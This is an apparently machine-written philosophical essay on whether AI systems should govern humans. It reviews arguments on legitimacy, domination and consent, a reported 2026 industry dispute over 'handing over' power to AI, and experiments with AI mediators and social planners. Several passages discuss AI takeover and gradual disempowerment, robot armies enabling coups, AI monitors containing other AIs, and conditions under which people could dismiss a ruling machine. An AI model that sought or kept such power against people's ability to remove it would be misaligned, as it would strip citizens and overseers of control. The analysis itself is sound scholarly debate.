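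Estlund holds that political power needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise. If university graduates got extra votes, for example, other citizens could reasonably suspect them of biases that nobody had yet noticed. This objection applies less to a machine, because its rule would not rank any citizen above another, and its forecasts might be so good that no reasonable person could deny their accuracy. But somebody in Sund could accept every forecast about the feud and still reject the machine's judgement that peace matters more than an apology.

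Estlund also argues that authority does not always need actual consent, because refusing consent is sometimes wrong. In his example, a flight attendant orders an uninjured passenger to help the wounded after a plane crash, and the passenger has a duty to obey even if he refuses consent. An AI that organised the evacuation of a burning city might have authority over the residents for the same reason. But the flight attendant's authority ends when the ambulances arrive, so the argument supports emergency powers and not a permanent government.

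Another philosopher, Joseph Raz, argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that someone normally has authority over you if you would comply better with the reasons that already apply to you by following their directives than by relying on your own judgement. This is close to the error model. Raz makes an exception for matters in which deciding for yourself is more important than deciding well, so the value of a would be very high there. On his view, a machine could have authority over Tomas's insulin but not his friendships, and it might have less authority over the insulin of a doctor with diabetes. This is a plausible account of why people should often do what a good machine tells them, but it would give the machine powers that varied by subject and from person to person.

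Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at the AI company OpenAI, expects machines to surpass human intellect but still defends people's standing. In Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, adapted from a lecture he gave at Harvard in October 2026, he writes that his neighbour's better judgement does not make him less of a full citizen, and that he sees no reason why a cleverer machine should. He thinks that arguments which deny machines "genuine understanding" will fail, so he bases human primacy on history instead, since humans built civilisation and discovered morality and law. This argument is weaker than the comparison with the neighbour, which does not depend on who built civilisation. Nobody alive discovered law, and Ball concedes that machines which have read nearly the whole written record are in some sense heirs to it too.

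Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher, would object even to a machine that never gave an unwelcome order. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that a slave with a kind master is still unfree. He later illustrated this with Nora, from Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald dotes on her and lets her do almost anything she likes, but law and custom would let him forbid nearly all of it. She can do as she likes only while he is willing to let her, so she has to charm him and watch his moods. Pettit calls this domination, by which he means being subject to a power that could interfere at will, even if it never does. In his view, it ends only when the people subject to a power control its use.

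Defenders of machine rule can reply that Torvald might turn nasty, while a machine with permanently good values would not. This would remove most of the danger, if anyone could be sure of it, but Pettit's complaint would remain because people would still be doing what they liked only with the machine's permission. People disagree about how much that matters if the permission is certain never to be withdrawn. Someone who objects to domination only because it puts people at risk should be satisfied with the reliable machine, but someone who thinks it is degrading to live by another's permission should not.

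Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that having power over people does not always disempower them. A good basketball coach decides how the players train and who takes which position, but with their consent and for their benefit. Bales distinguishes three ways in which AI could disempower humanity: domination, which he defines as illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, the loss of the ability to build a good life, with food, shelter, friends and something meaningful to do; and disenfranchisement, the loss of human influence over where civilisation goes.

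Bales mostly leaves open how bad these would be, and his predictions assume AI systems that do not care whether humans flourish. Under a kind machine, the three would no longer occur together. People might be better able to build good lives than they are now, but have no say in the future of civilisation. Whether they should mind depends partly on what they had before. Bales notes that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is very different from a democracy losing it. A prisoner in the dictator's camps has no influence to lose and good reason to welcome the machine, though her grandchildren might regret that they could never vote it out.

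Bales also suggests that powerful machines could avoid dominating anyone by setting up institutions that limit what each of them can do to humans. This would protect people considerably if one machine went wrong. But if humans had no control over those institutions, Pettit would probably say that humans had acquired several masters who monitored each other.

C. S. Lewis feared well-meaning rulers more than greedy ones. A robber baron may grow tired or decide that he has enough, he wrote, but "those who torment us for our own good will torment us without end", because their consciences approve. The line comes from an essay on criminal punishment, in which Lewis objected to replacing sentences that fit the crime with treatment that lasts until experts declare the patient cured. Worstall, writing for the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes the passage to argue that the new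 powers of AI should go to people who want to get rich, because they will leave everyone else alone once they have the luxuries they want.

Lewis's point about limits applies well to machines. A machine does not get tired, and if its goal is to make lives go as well as possible, it will always find something else to improve. Designers could limit it by giving it a narrow task and an end date, as Goertzel gave his AI Nanny. Lewis's point about greed is less convincing. He said only that a robber baron's greed may at some point be satisfied, and robber barons have usually needed other people to work for them, which an owner of robot workers and robot soldiers would not.

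### The handover dispute of 2026

Scott Alexander starts from that last worry, since whoever commands a robot army can stage a coup. In his essay for Astral Codex Ten, he argues that requiring several officials to agree on each order would not help, because they could divide the power among themselves. He considers requiring a majority of voters to approve every order with private digital keys, but doubts that anyone would implement it. A coup with such an army might also be permanent, so a dictator would need to succeed only once. He admits that his own solution, robot soldiers loyal to democracy, is a form of handover.

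Ball starts from nearly the same premise but draws a different conclusion. In *These Parchment Barriers*, he argues that rulers have always needed soldiers and police to obey them and workers to pay taxes. If machines fight and data centres produce the revenue, ordinary people may have no bargaining power left. Ball asks how to restructure a free society so that they keep some. The danger he and Alexander describe doesn't settle how much power to give machines. A soldier can refuse to fire on parliament without becoming the government, but refusing orders is still a large power. In a disputed election, two candidates would each order the army to remove the other, and the machines would have to decide which one had the democratic claim to office.

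Alexander needs a separate argument to get from a loyal army to an AI that makes laws, so he claims that the state is a service provider. He thinks people resist the idea because they see a leader as the embodiment of a nation, whereas the liberal view is that a state exists to supply things like public order and redistribution. He argues that we would let robots collect rubbish if they did it more safely than humans, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently. He also insists on comparing AI with actual politicians, whose failings lead to deaths and keep people poor. He fears that another fifty years of political decline at the current rate would end in dictatorship, civil war or worse.

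This second point deserves more attention than critics usually give it, because AI government easily looks bad when compared with an ideal democracy. Estlund's objection also has little force against the AI that stands for president, since that AI would hold office because people voted for it, not because it was wise. The comparison with rubbish collection is weaker. A town can dismiss its rubbish collectors, and they do not command the army or decide what counts as rubbish, whereas legislators decide which services the state should provide and who pays for them.

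Teslo describes how someone who builds AI at one of the big companies told her that he did not prefer rule by a benevolent AI, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed and thought it much better than everybody dying. She asks how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, and what democracy would mean if people no longer decided the direction of their civilisation. She also doubts that humans would still be useful to one another. Alexander's strongest version of the argument assumes that we have determined "to our own satisfaction" that the AI is fully aligned, so he and Teslo partly disagree about a premise that he stipulates and she thinks nobody could verify. Even if somebody could verify it, her question about consent would remain, because "our own satisfaction" might mean the satisfaction of a few hundred engineers.

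The dispute became a public quarrel between companies when Axios published a report by Mills that relied on unnamed sources. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, the report described a consensus among some Anthropic employees associated with Dario Amodei that humans will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. In a reply reprinted by NDTV Profit, Amodei compares this view with the claim, made since ancient Greece and Rome, that autocrats decide faster and better than democracies do. He doubts that claim, but says that even if it were true, nobody should trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, a conclusion Estlund reaches through a longer argument.

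The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* quoted some of Amodei's earlier remarks alongside this reply. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders", giving orders to humans and to other AIs. In February 2026 he said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Neither remark directly contradicts his reply, because the first was a prediction and the second fits his distinction between letting AI carry out a task, such as driving a car, and letting it govern. But a world in which AIs lead and give humans orders is very close to what he now calls a terrible idea, and he did not explain how to avoid it.

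Another criticism is that Amodei applies his principle too late. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a legitimate democratic process would begin with whether to build such machines at all, and that nobody voted for this. Anthropic once helped convene about 1,000 Americans to revise the written principles for its AI, but the company chose the question and decided what to do with the answers. The objection is good, and it applies equally to Anthropic's rivals. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Common Dreams quotes the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian, who noticed that Wang never said his own company would slow down. Fithian thinks the obvious alternative is to stop training new frontier models and negotiate with China to make the halt international.

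Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, accepts that a handover is deeply unpopular and not a good solution. But he argues that every alternative he has seen either involves something worse or would quickly fail, except not building superintelligent AI in the first place. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, for example, proposes using trustworthy AIs to monitor and contain the others so that humans stay in charge. Mowshowitz praises the proposal but notes that it needs a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak does not know how to set. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* reports that Ball also suggested remedies in his lecture, which were to restrict knowledge about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalise the industry. The student writer objected that this would create a monopoly, from which Ball's employer would presumably benefit.

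If there were no alternative, that would be a reason to make the handover as safe as possible. It would not give the machine a right to rule, just as a lack of other candidates does not give a usurper that right. The alternative Mowshowitz names is not to build the machine. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would prohibit superintelligent systems. So the claim that critics have no plan depends on a political judgement that governments will not agree to stop, or could not enforce an agreement if they did.

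### Consent and exit

Consent would answer much of the case against a machine ruler, since Dworkin counts an act as paternalistic only if the person affected has not consented to it. In Pettit's example, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells her to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice. When she refuses him a whisky that evening, she is not dominating him, because she is following his instructions and he can change them by the next night. A town that gave a machine control of its water on the same terms would have little reason to complain.

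Most proposals would give a machine far more control than a person gives up by handing over the key to a cupboard, and for much longer. A majority vote for a machine ruler would also bind the minority and everyone born later. Democracies bind these people too, and the usual justification is that they can win a later vote. That justification no longer applies if the vote for a machine ruler is the last one.

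People would also need to know what they were agreeing to. Forethought has published an argument for handing over to AIs that reflect carefully on ethics and act on their conclusions, even when these depart from current practice. The concern is that AIs with fixed values might preserve the moral beliefs of the twenty-first century forever, including our mistakes. That risk is serious, as we can see by imagining that the people of 1700 had fixed their own beliefs in place. But nobody can give informed consent to conclusions that a machine has not reached yet, and a machine that revises its values could end up ruling on principles that nobody voted for. Regular votes would reduce both the risk of preserving our mistakes and the problem of consent, but they would also let people reject a moral discovery because they did not like it.

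Robert Nozick doubted that a vote does as much for freedom as this suggests. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) includes a "Tale of the Slave" in nine stages. The slave's master is brutal at first but becomes kinder. He then lets his slaves work for wages in the city if they send him three-sevenths of their earnings, and later transfers his powers to a vote of his 10,000 other slaves. Eventually they let the slave vote too, although his vote makes a difference only if theirs are tied. Nozick asks which step made him free. If none did, electing the machine would not make people free either. Pettit could reply that voting is only part of popular control, which also needs courts, rights and the power to contest decisions. Still, the tale shows that one vote among millions gives a person very little control.

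Nozick preferred to rely on people's freedom to leave. The same book describes a "framework for utopia", in which people can found communities, join any that will have them, and move out again. He thought no single community could be best for people as different as Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the monk Thomas Merton. A community can be as strict as its members like, so long as they are free to go. Bad communities lose their members, so nobody has to know in advance which designs are good. Under these rules, Harle could hand its schools, diets and quarrels to a paternalist machine while the people of Sund went on arguing, and anyone who could not stand life in Harle could move downstream to Sund.

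This answers more of the objections than a single vote does, since each resident of Harle has some real choice about being there. It would also let people learn from experience. But Nozick recognised that leaving can be hard, that somebody has to stop communities from imprisoning their members, and that children need to hear about other communities. Machine rule makes all of these problems harder. If a single machine governs the world, there is nowhere else to go. If an AI guards the borders between communities, the right to leave depends on its goodwill, so Pettit's complaint applies to that AI too. A machine that shapes what people want could let everyone leave and still keep every resident. Harle and Sund also share a river, so even if people can move between them, the two towns still need some way to decide things together.

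### Whether people could still take power back

That leaves the power to dismiss the machine. A right of dismissal in the constitution is easy to write. For it to work, at least four things have to be true:

1. People can find out how the machine is governing from sources that it does not control.
2. They can reach a decision together through a procedure that it does not run.
3. Something besides the machine's own goodwill makes it comply.
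4. Somebody else can do its work the next morning.

Alexander's democratic soldiers would help with the third condition because, if they were separate from the governing AI, they could enforce a vote to remove it. But nothing else could enforce a vote to remove the soldiers, which is presumably why he calls this arrangement more final than relying on human troops.

People could lose the other conditions without anyone deciding that they should. Hyperdimensional describes a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and allocate its capital better than humans can, even humans with AI to help them. Human managers only slow the company down, so its owners have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI. If every company does this, people lose control of the economy, even though each decision was sensible and no machine rebelled. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee,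 known online as roon, who says that organisations give more and more of themselves over to AI, whatever their original goal.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues call this process gradual disempowerment in a 2025 paper of that name. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, audiences, taxpayers and soldiers. Once AI can fill these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes. When people lose influence in one area, it also becomes harder for them to regain it in the others. For instance, a state funded by taxes on automated companies has less reason to respond to unemployed voters who want it to regulate those companies.

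Imagine that Sund holds a fair vote to dismiss its machine after thirty years, and the machine accepts the result. But nobody under fifty has ever run the pumps, and the engineers who could have trained them are dead. The machine honestly forecasts that the water will fail within a week, so the council asks it to stay on. The town still has the right to dismiss the machine, but can't use it without losing its water supply. A constitutional right can also decay because nobody uses it. British monarchs still have the legal power to refuse assent to a bill, but the last to do so was Queen Anne in 1708, and a king who tried it today would more likely lose the crown than stop the bill.

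A machine that governed well would speed up this decay. A commenter on the LessWrong post *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* points out that if the AIs perform well, nothing exposes the loss of human skill, and keeping people trained starts to seem like a waste of money. The commenter concludes that preserving institutions would not be enough, and that people would also have to keep practising decision-making when it seemed least necessary.

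None of this has to happen. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative. A society could also plan from the start for dismissing the machine. It could make the machine's powers expire every five years unless people voted to renew them, let it run the water supply but not the courts, and have humans run everything in each town for one month a year to stay in practice. Competition would weaken such rules, because a town that skipped its month would be richer than its neighbours, so the towns would need to bind one another to them. People would also make mistakes during that month that the machine would have avoided, and some of those mistakes would hurt someone.

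## Experiments with machines that mediate disputes and steer groups

Researchers have tested machines that mediate disputes and steer groups on paid volunteers, but no town has used one to settle its disputes. The machines drafted statements for groups that disagreed, reworded messages, moved hostile posts out of sight, divided money and suggested who should deal with whom. Most of this was nudging or mediating. Only the machine that divided money made decisions, and participants could vote on whether to keep its rule.

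### How the Habermas Machine finds common ground

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposed that rational people who debate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named an AI mediator after him. The Habermas Machine, which they built mostly at Google DeepMind, deals with each member of a group in private, as some human mediators do, and tries to write a statement that all of them will endorse. More than 5,000 British adults took part, usually in groups of five. A round on one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, took about 15 minutes:

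1. Each member privately writes a short opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model, trained on the opinions of earlier groups and the statements they rated highly, drafts 16 possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the 16 drafts, judging by what that member wrote.
4. The machine runs a simulated election with these predicted rankings. Every member counts equally, and the voting method stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. The machine repeats the process to produce several winning drafts.
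5. The members rank these drafts themselves, and each privately criticises the one that comes top.
6. The machine writes new statements from the opinions, the top draft and the criticisms, and the members rank those too.
7. The members choose between the best first draft and the best revision.

Group members preferred the revised statement about two times in three. To test whether people favoured a later version simply because they had worked on it, the team ran another 50 groups in which some of the second-round statements ignored the criticisms. Members ranked the statements that used the criticisms above those that ignored them.

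To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random as mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Neither they nor the machine could revise what they had written. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. The machine's statements were about a fifth longer, and people tended to rate longer statements more highly, but members still endorsed the machine's statements more after the team adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries and no more likely to include the minority's view.

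The members' own opinions moved too. The team measured agreement by subtracting the share of a group on one side from the share on the other, so a five-person group split four to one scores 60 points and one split three to two scores 20. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, which is what we would see if one person changed sides in one out of every five groups. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not converge.

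This convergence may not depend on the AI. Opinions converged in much the same way in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the procedure works whoever writes the statement. That comparison was exploratory, but if it holds up, the AI's main advantage is that it can write a statement in seconds and serve any number of groups.

The machine's revised statements gave minority opinions a weight of 36 per cent, although people in the minority made up only 29 per cent of the divided groups on average. Opinion still drifted towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

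In April and May 2023 the team also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. On five of its nine questions, separate groups shifted in the same direction. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while opinion on Brexit did not change. The team tested whether slanted statements had caused these shifts and found no significant link, although the estimate pointed slightly in that direction. If governments used such a system, even a small slant would push thousands of groups the same way.

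There seems to be no independent replication yet, but there are many critics. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus. Mouffe would object too, since she thinks every consensus excludes somebody. Tessler and colleagues reply that members may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, without sharing all of its views. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up by members of the same team, defines common ground as whatever people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they do not deeply believe it. A group could use such a statement to see what it still has to vote on. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the 56 per cent less impressive, because people can endorse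 a statement that resolves nothing they were arguing about.

### Rewording an argument about guns

Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, tested an AI assistant that suggests ways to reword a message before it is sent. In October 2022 they recruited 1,574 Americans and paired people who disagreed about gun laws to discuss them online. In some pairs, one person had an assistant based on GPT-3, a language model now several generations old. On every other turn, it suggested three new versions of that person's message. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that people may legitimately disagree, and one was more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit them or keep the original, and accepted a suggestion two-thirds of the time.

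The writers' partners benefited most. When the writer had received at least one suggestion, the partner rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats did. Partners also scored 2.5 points higher on willingness to respect people who disagreed with them about guns, and about 6 points higher when the chat was long enough for four suggestions. The writers gained a similar amount of respect for their opponents but did not enjoy the conversation more. Neither group changed its mind about guns more than people without an assistant did. This pleased the researchers, who wanted to improve the arguments rather than change people's views.

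There are two reasons to be cautious about the larger figure. First, only 44 per cent of participants were in chats that ran to full length, and people who stay in an argument may differ from people who leave, although the researchers compared those who stayed with people whose ordinary chats lasted equally long. Second, the researchers found no lasting effect when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

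The assistant did not override the writer, who saw every suggestion and could refuse it. The partner's position is less clear, because Argyle and colleagues do not say in the main text whether they told partners about the assistant. A partner who reads "I can see you care a lot about this issue" will probably feel understood, even if the writer only clicked on a suggestion. Christie would probably say that the software had taken a little of the argument away from the two people. But people can mean words they did not write, as when they send a printed sympathy card. Asking partners whether they felt understood cannot show whether the writer came to understand them any better.

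### Mediating a quarrel over a refund

Two people who disagree about gun laws can both keep their opinions, but in a dispute somebody may have to give way. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested an AI mediator on such a dispute. A buyer ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller says the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. They have to settle the refund, both reviews and whether anyone apologises.

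The 164 people who played the seller had an AI mediator, a human mediator or none. One language model read each new message and rated the need to step in on a scale of one to ten. If the rating was above seven, a stronger model wrote to both sides. The 50 human mediators were novices recruited online and worked from the same short instructions. All the mediators could see how much each side cared about each issue.

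The AI reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human mediators did. It also suggested more trade-offs, where each side gives up what it cares about less. For example, a buyer who mainly wants the money and a seller who mainly wants the bad review gone can both do well. The evidence that the AI led to better deals was weaker, because its advantage over human mediators in disputes with more room for trade-offs was only marginally significant.

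The buyer in every dispute was also an AI, so the mediator had only one person to calm. The researchers had a good reason for this, because many human buyers never get angry, which would have left the mediator with little to do. But an AI buyer has no personal stake in the dispute. The sellers learned only after the experiment that the buyer was an AI.

The design also treats an apology as something to trade. Before the dispute, sellers divided 100 points among the four issues according to how much they cared about each, and gave the apology only 15 on average. That seems right for a dispute over a stranger's jersey, but it would be wrong for the flooded cemetery in Sund, where people might not accept any amount of water in place of an apology. A mediator trained on refund disputes might keep offering them water.

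*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that uses AI at an earlier stage, to prepare people for mediation. Its two studies tested the system on a conflict between roommates, with 38 and 22 participants, and relied on what people reported immediately afterwards. The researchers say the results may not carry over to workplaces or families, and they want to follow people into real negotiations.

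### Moving hostile posts out of sight

A machine can also reduce hostility by changing what people read, without talking to them. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that did this on X during the American election campaign. *Science* published a later version of the study in 2025. The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who agreed to install a browser extension. For three days it only recorded what they saw. For the next seven, a language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. It counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them.

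In one experiment, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, and in a separate experiment it added more. Control groups kept their ordinary feeds. Participants then rated the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The results are consistent with true effects anywhere from almost nothing to about twice those sizes. People also felt less angry and sad while reading the calmer feed, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey.

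Piccardi and colleagues point out that 2 degrees is about as much as hostility between American parties has grown in three years. That comparison is fair, but the change also amounts to someone rating the other party at 32 instead of 30. The researchers took their final measurement the day after the experiment ended, so they could not tell how long the change would last.

A much longer experiment suggests that an effect of this size is real and does not grow much with time. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X users from September 2024 to February 2025. The 9,386 participants got either ordinary feeds or one of five alternatives, which promoted constructive posts, demoted toxic ones, added reliable news or showed posts that both parties might like. Across all five, the gap between people's feelings towards their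 own party and the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. The overall measure of polarisation fell by a tiny 0.03 standard deviations.

The new feeds had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed everybody's feed, because people would have less reason to write hostile posts and the change would also reach phones, where their extension did not work. This is plausible but untested. Earlier experiments with Meta, which brought back chronological feeds or showed people fewer posts from their own side, had no effect on polarisation.

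The people in these studies had agreed to let researchers change their feeds, but in the ten-day experiment 74 per cent noticed no effect on their experience. This helps the research, since people who guess the purpose of a study may adjust their answers, but it would be more worrying if a platform reranked everybody's posts without asking. Writing the list of eight attitudes also involves political judgement, as does choosing how many of them it takes to demote a post. Opposing cooperation with the other party is on the list, yet it is a legitimate position and sometimes a wise one. An argument against compromise would not be demoted on that ground alone, because the threshold is four attitudes.

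### Letting an AI divide the money

The experiments described above dealt with what people say and feel, but Harle and Sund also need a rule for sharing water. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained an AI to invent a money-sharing rule that players would vote for. Four players each receive some coins every round and privately decide how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60 per cent, and a "referee" divides it among them. If the referee divides it equally, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin put in, so each player earns more by contributing nothing and taking a share of what the others contribute.

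Suppose one player has 10 coins and gives 5, while three poorer players have 4 each and give everything. The pool of 17 coins grows to 27.2. Three standard rules divide it like this:

| Rule | Basis for sharing | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | Coins given | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of one's own coins given | 3.9 | 7.8 |

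The third rule looks generous to people who start with little, but it gives the richer player a poor deal. In this example, she ends the round with 8.9 coins (the 5 she didn't spend plus 3.9), when she could have kept all 10 by giving nothing. If rich players stop giving, the pool shrinks for everyone.

To look for a better rule, the researchers first trained neural networks to imitate how people had played. The AI tried out rules on these imitation players and adjusted the rules to win more votes. New groups of people then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted on which to use for a final block of paid rounds. The researchers then repeated the process using the new results.

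The AI arrived at a rule close to the liberal egalitarian one, except that players who gave less than about half of their coins got almost nothing back. It won 66 per cent of the vote against equal shares, 61 per cent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule. But it did no better than the liberal egalitarian rule when players started with the most unequal numbers of coins. It also won 62 per cent against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 a vote.

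Players did not know which referee was an AI, so they were voting on the rules, not on whether a machine should govern. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that some players might have preferred a human referee if they had known. They also insist that the results do not support "AI government", and describe the AI as a way to design policies that elected people would carry out.

A rule that wins votes can also be unfair. In the unequal games, three of the four voters were poor. The researchers trained another AI on imaginary players who cared only about their own winnings, and its rule gave the rich player very little. She stopped contributing, everyone lost money, and real people preferred the original AI's rule. The rich player was therefore safe mainly because she could withhold her coins. If a government could take them, treating her well would do much less to help a machine maximise votes.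 In the valley, the larger town would have most of the votes, and the smaller one could not withhold anything unless it was upstream.

### Choosing people's neighbours

In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) tested an AI "social planner" that suggested changes to who interacted with whom, without changing the rewards. Sixteen players, each linked to some of the others, played 15 rounds for real money. In every round, a player could cooperate, paying 5 cents per neighbour to give each one 10 cents, or do nothing and keep the money. The planner then suggested links to make or break, which players could accept or refuse.

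Groups started with about 70 per cent of players cooperating. By the last round, this had fallen to 43 per cent in groups whose links never changed, 57 per cent when the planner made suggestions at random, and 61 per cent when it followed an older strategy of separating cooperators from everyone else. Under the AI planner, cooperation rose to 78 per cent. The main comparison is between 208 people in 13 groups with the AI planner and 176 people in 11 groups with fixed links. Since people in the same group influence each other, it is safer to treat this as 24 cases than as nearly 400.

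The AI moved selfish players to the edge of the network, where they had only a few neighbours, nearly all of them cooperative. Earlier researchers had assumed that selfish players would learn to cooperate if others shunned them. The AI was more forgiving at the start and more protective of cooperators later. Selfish players never earned less on average than cooperators, yet many of them began to cooperate.

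This counts a little against Hobbes, who expected people to keep the peace only when they would lose more than they gained by breaking it. But Koster and colleagues found that players liked a rule that punished free riders, and the stakes in both games were a few pounds or dollars. People may follow a good example when it costs them 25 cents but refuse when it would mean losing a harvest.

The researchers also tested whether the strategy needed an AI. They wrote a simple planner that chose its suggestions from a table of probabilities, based only on who had cooperated and which round it was. With 224 new players, it worked about as well as the AI. A person with a printed table could carry out the strategy the AI had discovered, so at least in games this simple, people can learn from machines without being governed by them.

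Older work shows that the same idea can raise or lower cooperation, depending on the details. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) studied networks with 1,024 people. When they added bots that rearranged the links around them, cooperation rose from 60 to 79 per cent. McKee and colleagues tried a central planner that also aimed to cluster cooperators together, and cooperation fell.

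Players could refuse individual links, but that was not the same as refusing the planner's overall strategy, which was based on the whole network and which nobody explained to them. McKee and colleagues suggest that a language model could explain such a strategy in future, and that people should be able to opt out entirely. In a real town, a person's links would be her friends and colleagues, and she might want to know if a machine had moved her to the edge of the network because it classified her as selfish.

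### From paid volunteers to a real feud

These experiments differ from a real conflict in how long they lasted and in how much people knew.

| Study | Time with the machine | Last measurement | What people knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues | About an hour, or three weekly hours in the assembly | Straight after deliberating | An algorithm wrote the statements |
| Argyle and colleagues | One chat | Nearly three months later | Writers saw the suggestions |
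| Hale and Gratch | One chat | Straight after the chat | They learned afterwards which parties were AIs |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Seven days | The next day | They had installed an extension; most noticed no effect |
| Stray and colleagues | Up to six months | While the feeds were still running | They had installed an extension |
| Koster and colleagues | Ten rounds for each rule | During the game | Not which referee was an AI |
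| McKee and colleagues | 15 rounds | The last round | They saw each suggestion and could refuse it |

The stakes were also low. A seller who walked out of the refund dispute lost the chance of a $3 bonus. Higher stakes might make people try harder to agree, but they would give people a reason to deceive the machine. The Habermas Machine uses what people write about themselves to predict what they will accept. This works if they are honest. If its statement decided how much water Harle received, Harle's growers would soon learn to write that they could not accept less than 70 units. None of these experiments shows how well a machine mediates between people who are trying to manipulate it.

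The participants were also willing, and had seldom met before. Tessler and colleagues vetted their questions to avoid provoking offensive remarks, which was sensible but excluded the kind of quarrel a peacekeeper would face. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study in which people were less willing to take part in deliberation if an AI ran it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. In Sund, the people who care most about the cemetery might be the first to refuse. An agreement among everyone else would look impressive but would not settle the feud.

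Suppose they did take part, and the Habermas Machine wrote that the flood of 1961 caused lasting pain and that both towns deserve a fair share of the river. Everyone in the valley might endorse this, and having agreed on something, they may find it easier to talk about the water. But nobody in Harle would have admitted opening the sluice without warning or apologised for it. A woman whose parents lie in the flooded cemetery may care more about seeing the face of the person apologising than about the wording. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their method may lose what people gain from meeting in person, such as gestures and the chance to form relationships. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, similarly argues that AI should strengthen the human side of deliberation.

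Where these machines help, they may have to keep running for the benefits to last. The benefits of the gun chats disappeared within three months, and nobody has shown that the calmer feeds have any effect after they are switched off. Piccardi and colleagues and Stray and colleagues both note that a platform could simply leave its new ranking in place. That would solve the practical problem, but a town that relied on a machine to keep its arguments civil would have another reason to keep using it.

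## Experiments on how people respond to being managed

The mediators and planners described above mostly made suggestions, which people could refuse. A paternalist machine would not let them refuse. Defenders of such a machine usually assume that only results matter, that a well-meaning manager can tell what other people need, and that people would notice if the manager got it wrong. Economists and psychologists have tested all three assumptions, mostly on students and with small amounts of money at stake.

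### The same fine, chosen or imposed

Even if only results matter, there are signs that a good rule's success depends partly on who makes it. *Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) cites earlier research in which farmers broke irrigation rules less often when they had written the rules themselves. If writing the rules made them more willing to obey, that would matter a great deal in Harle and Sund. But farmers who write their own rules may just be more cooperative and would have obeyed anybody's rules. Dal Bó and colleagues designed their experiment to separate these two explanations.

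They put 276 students at Brown University into groups of four. In each round, the computer paired each student with another member of the group, and both privately chose whether to cooperate or defect. They earned points, worth two cents each, as follows:

| Your choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 50 | 10 |
| Defect, no fine | 60 | 40 |
| Defect, with the fine | 48 | 40 |

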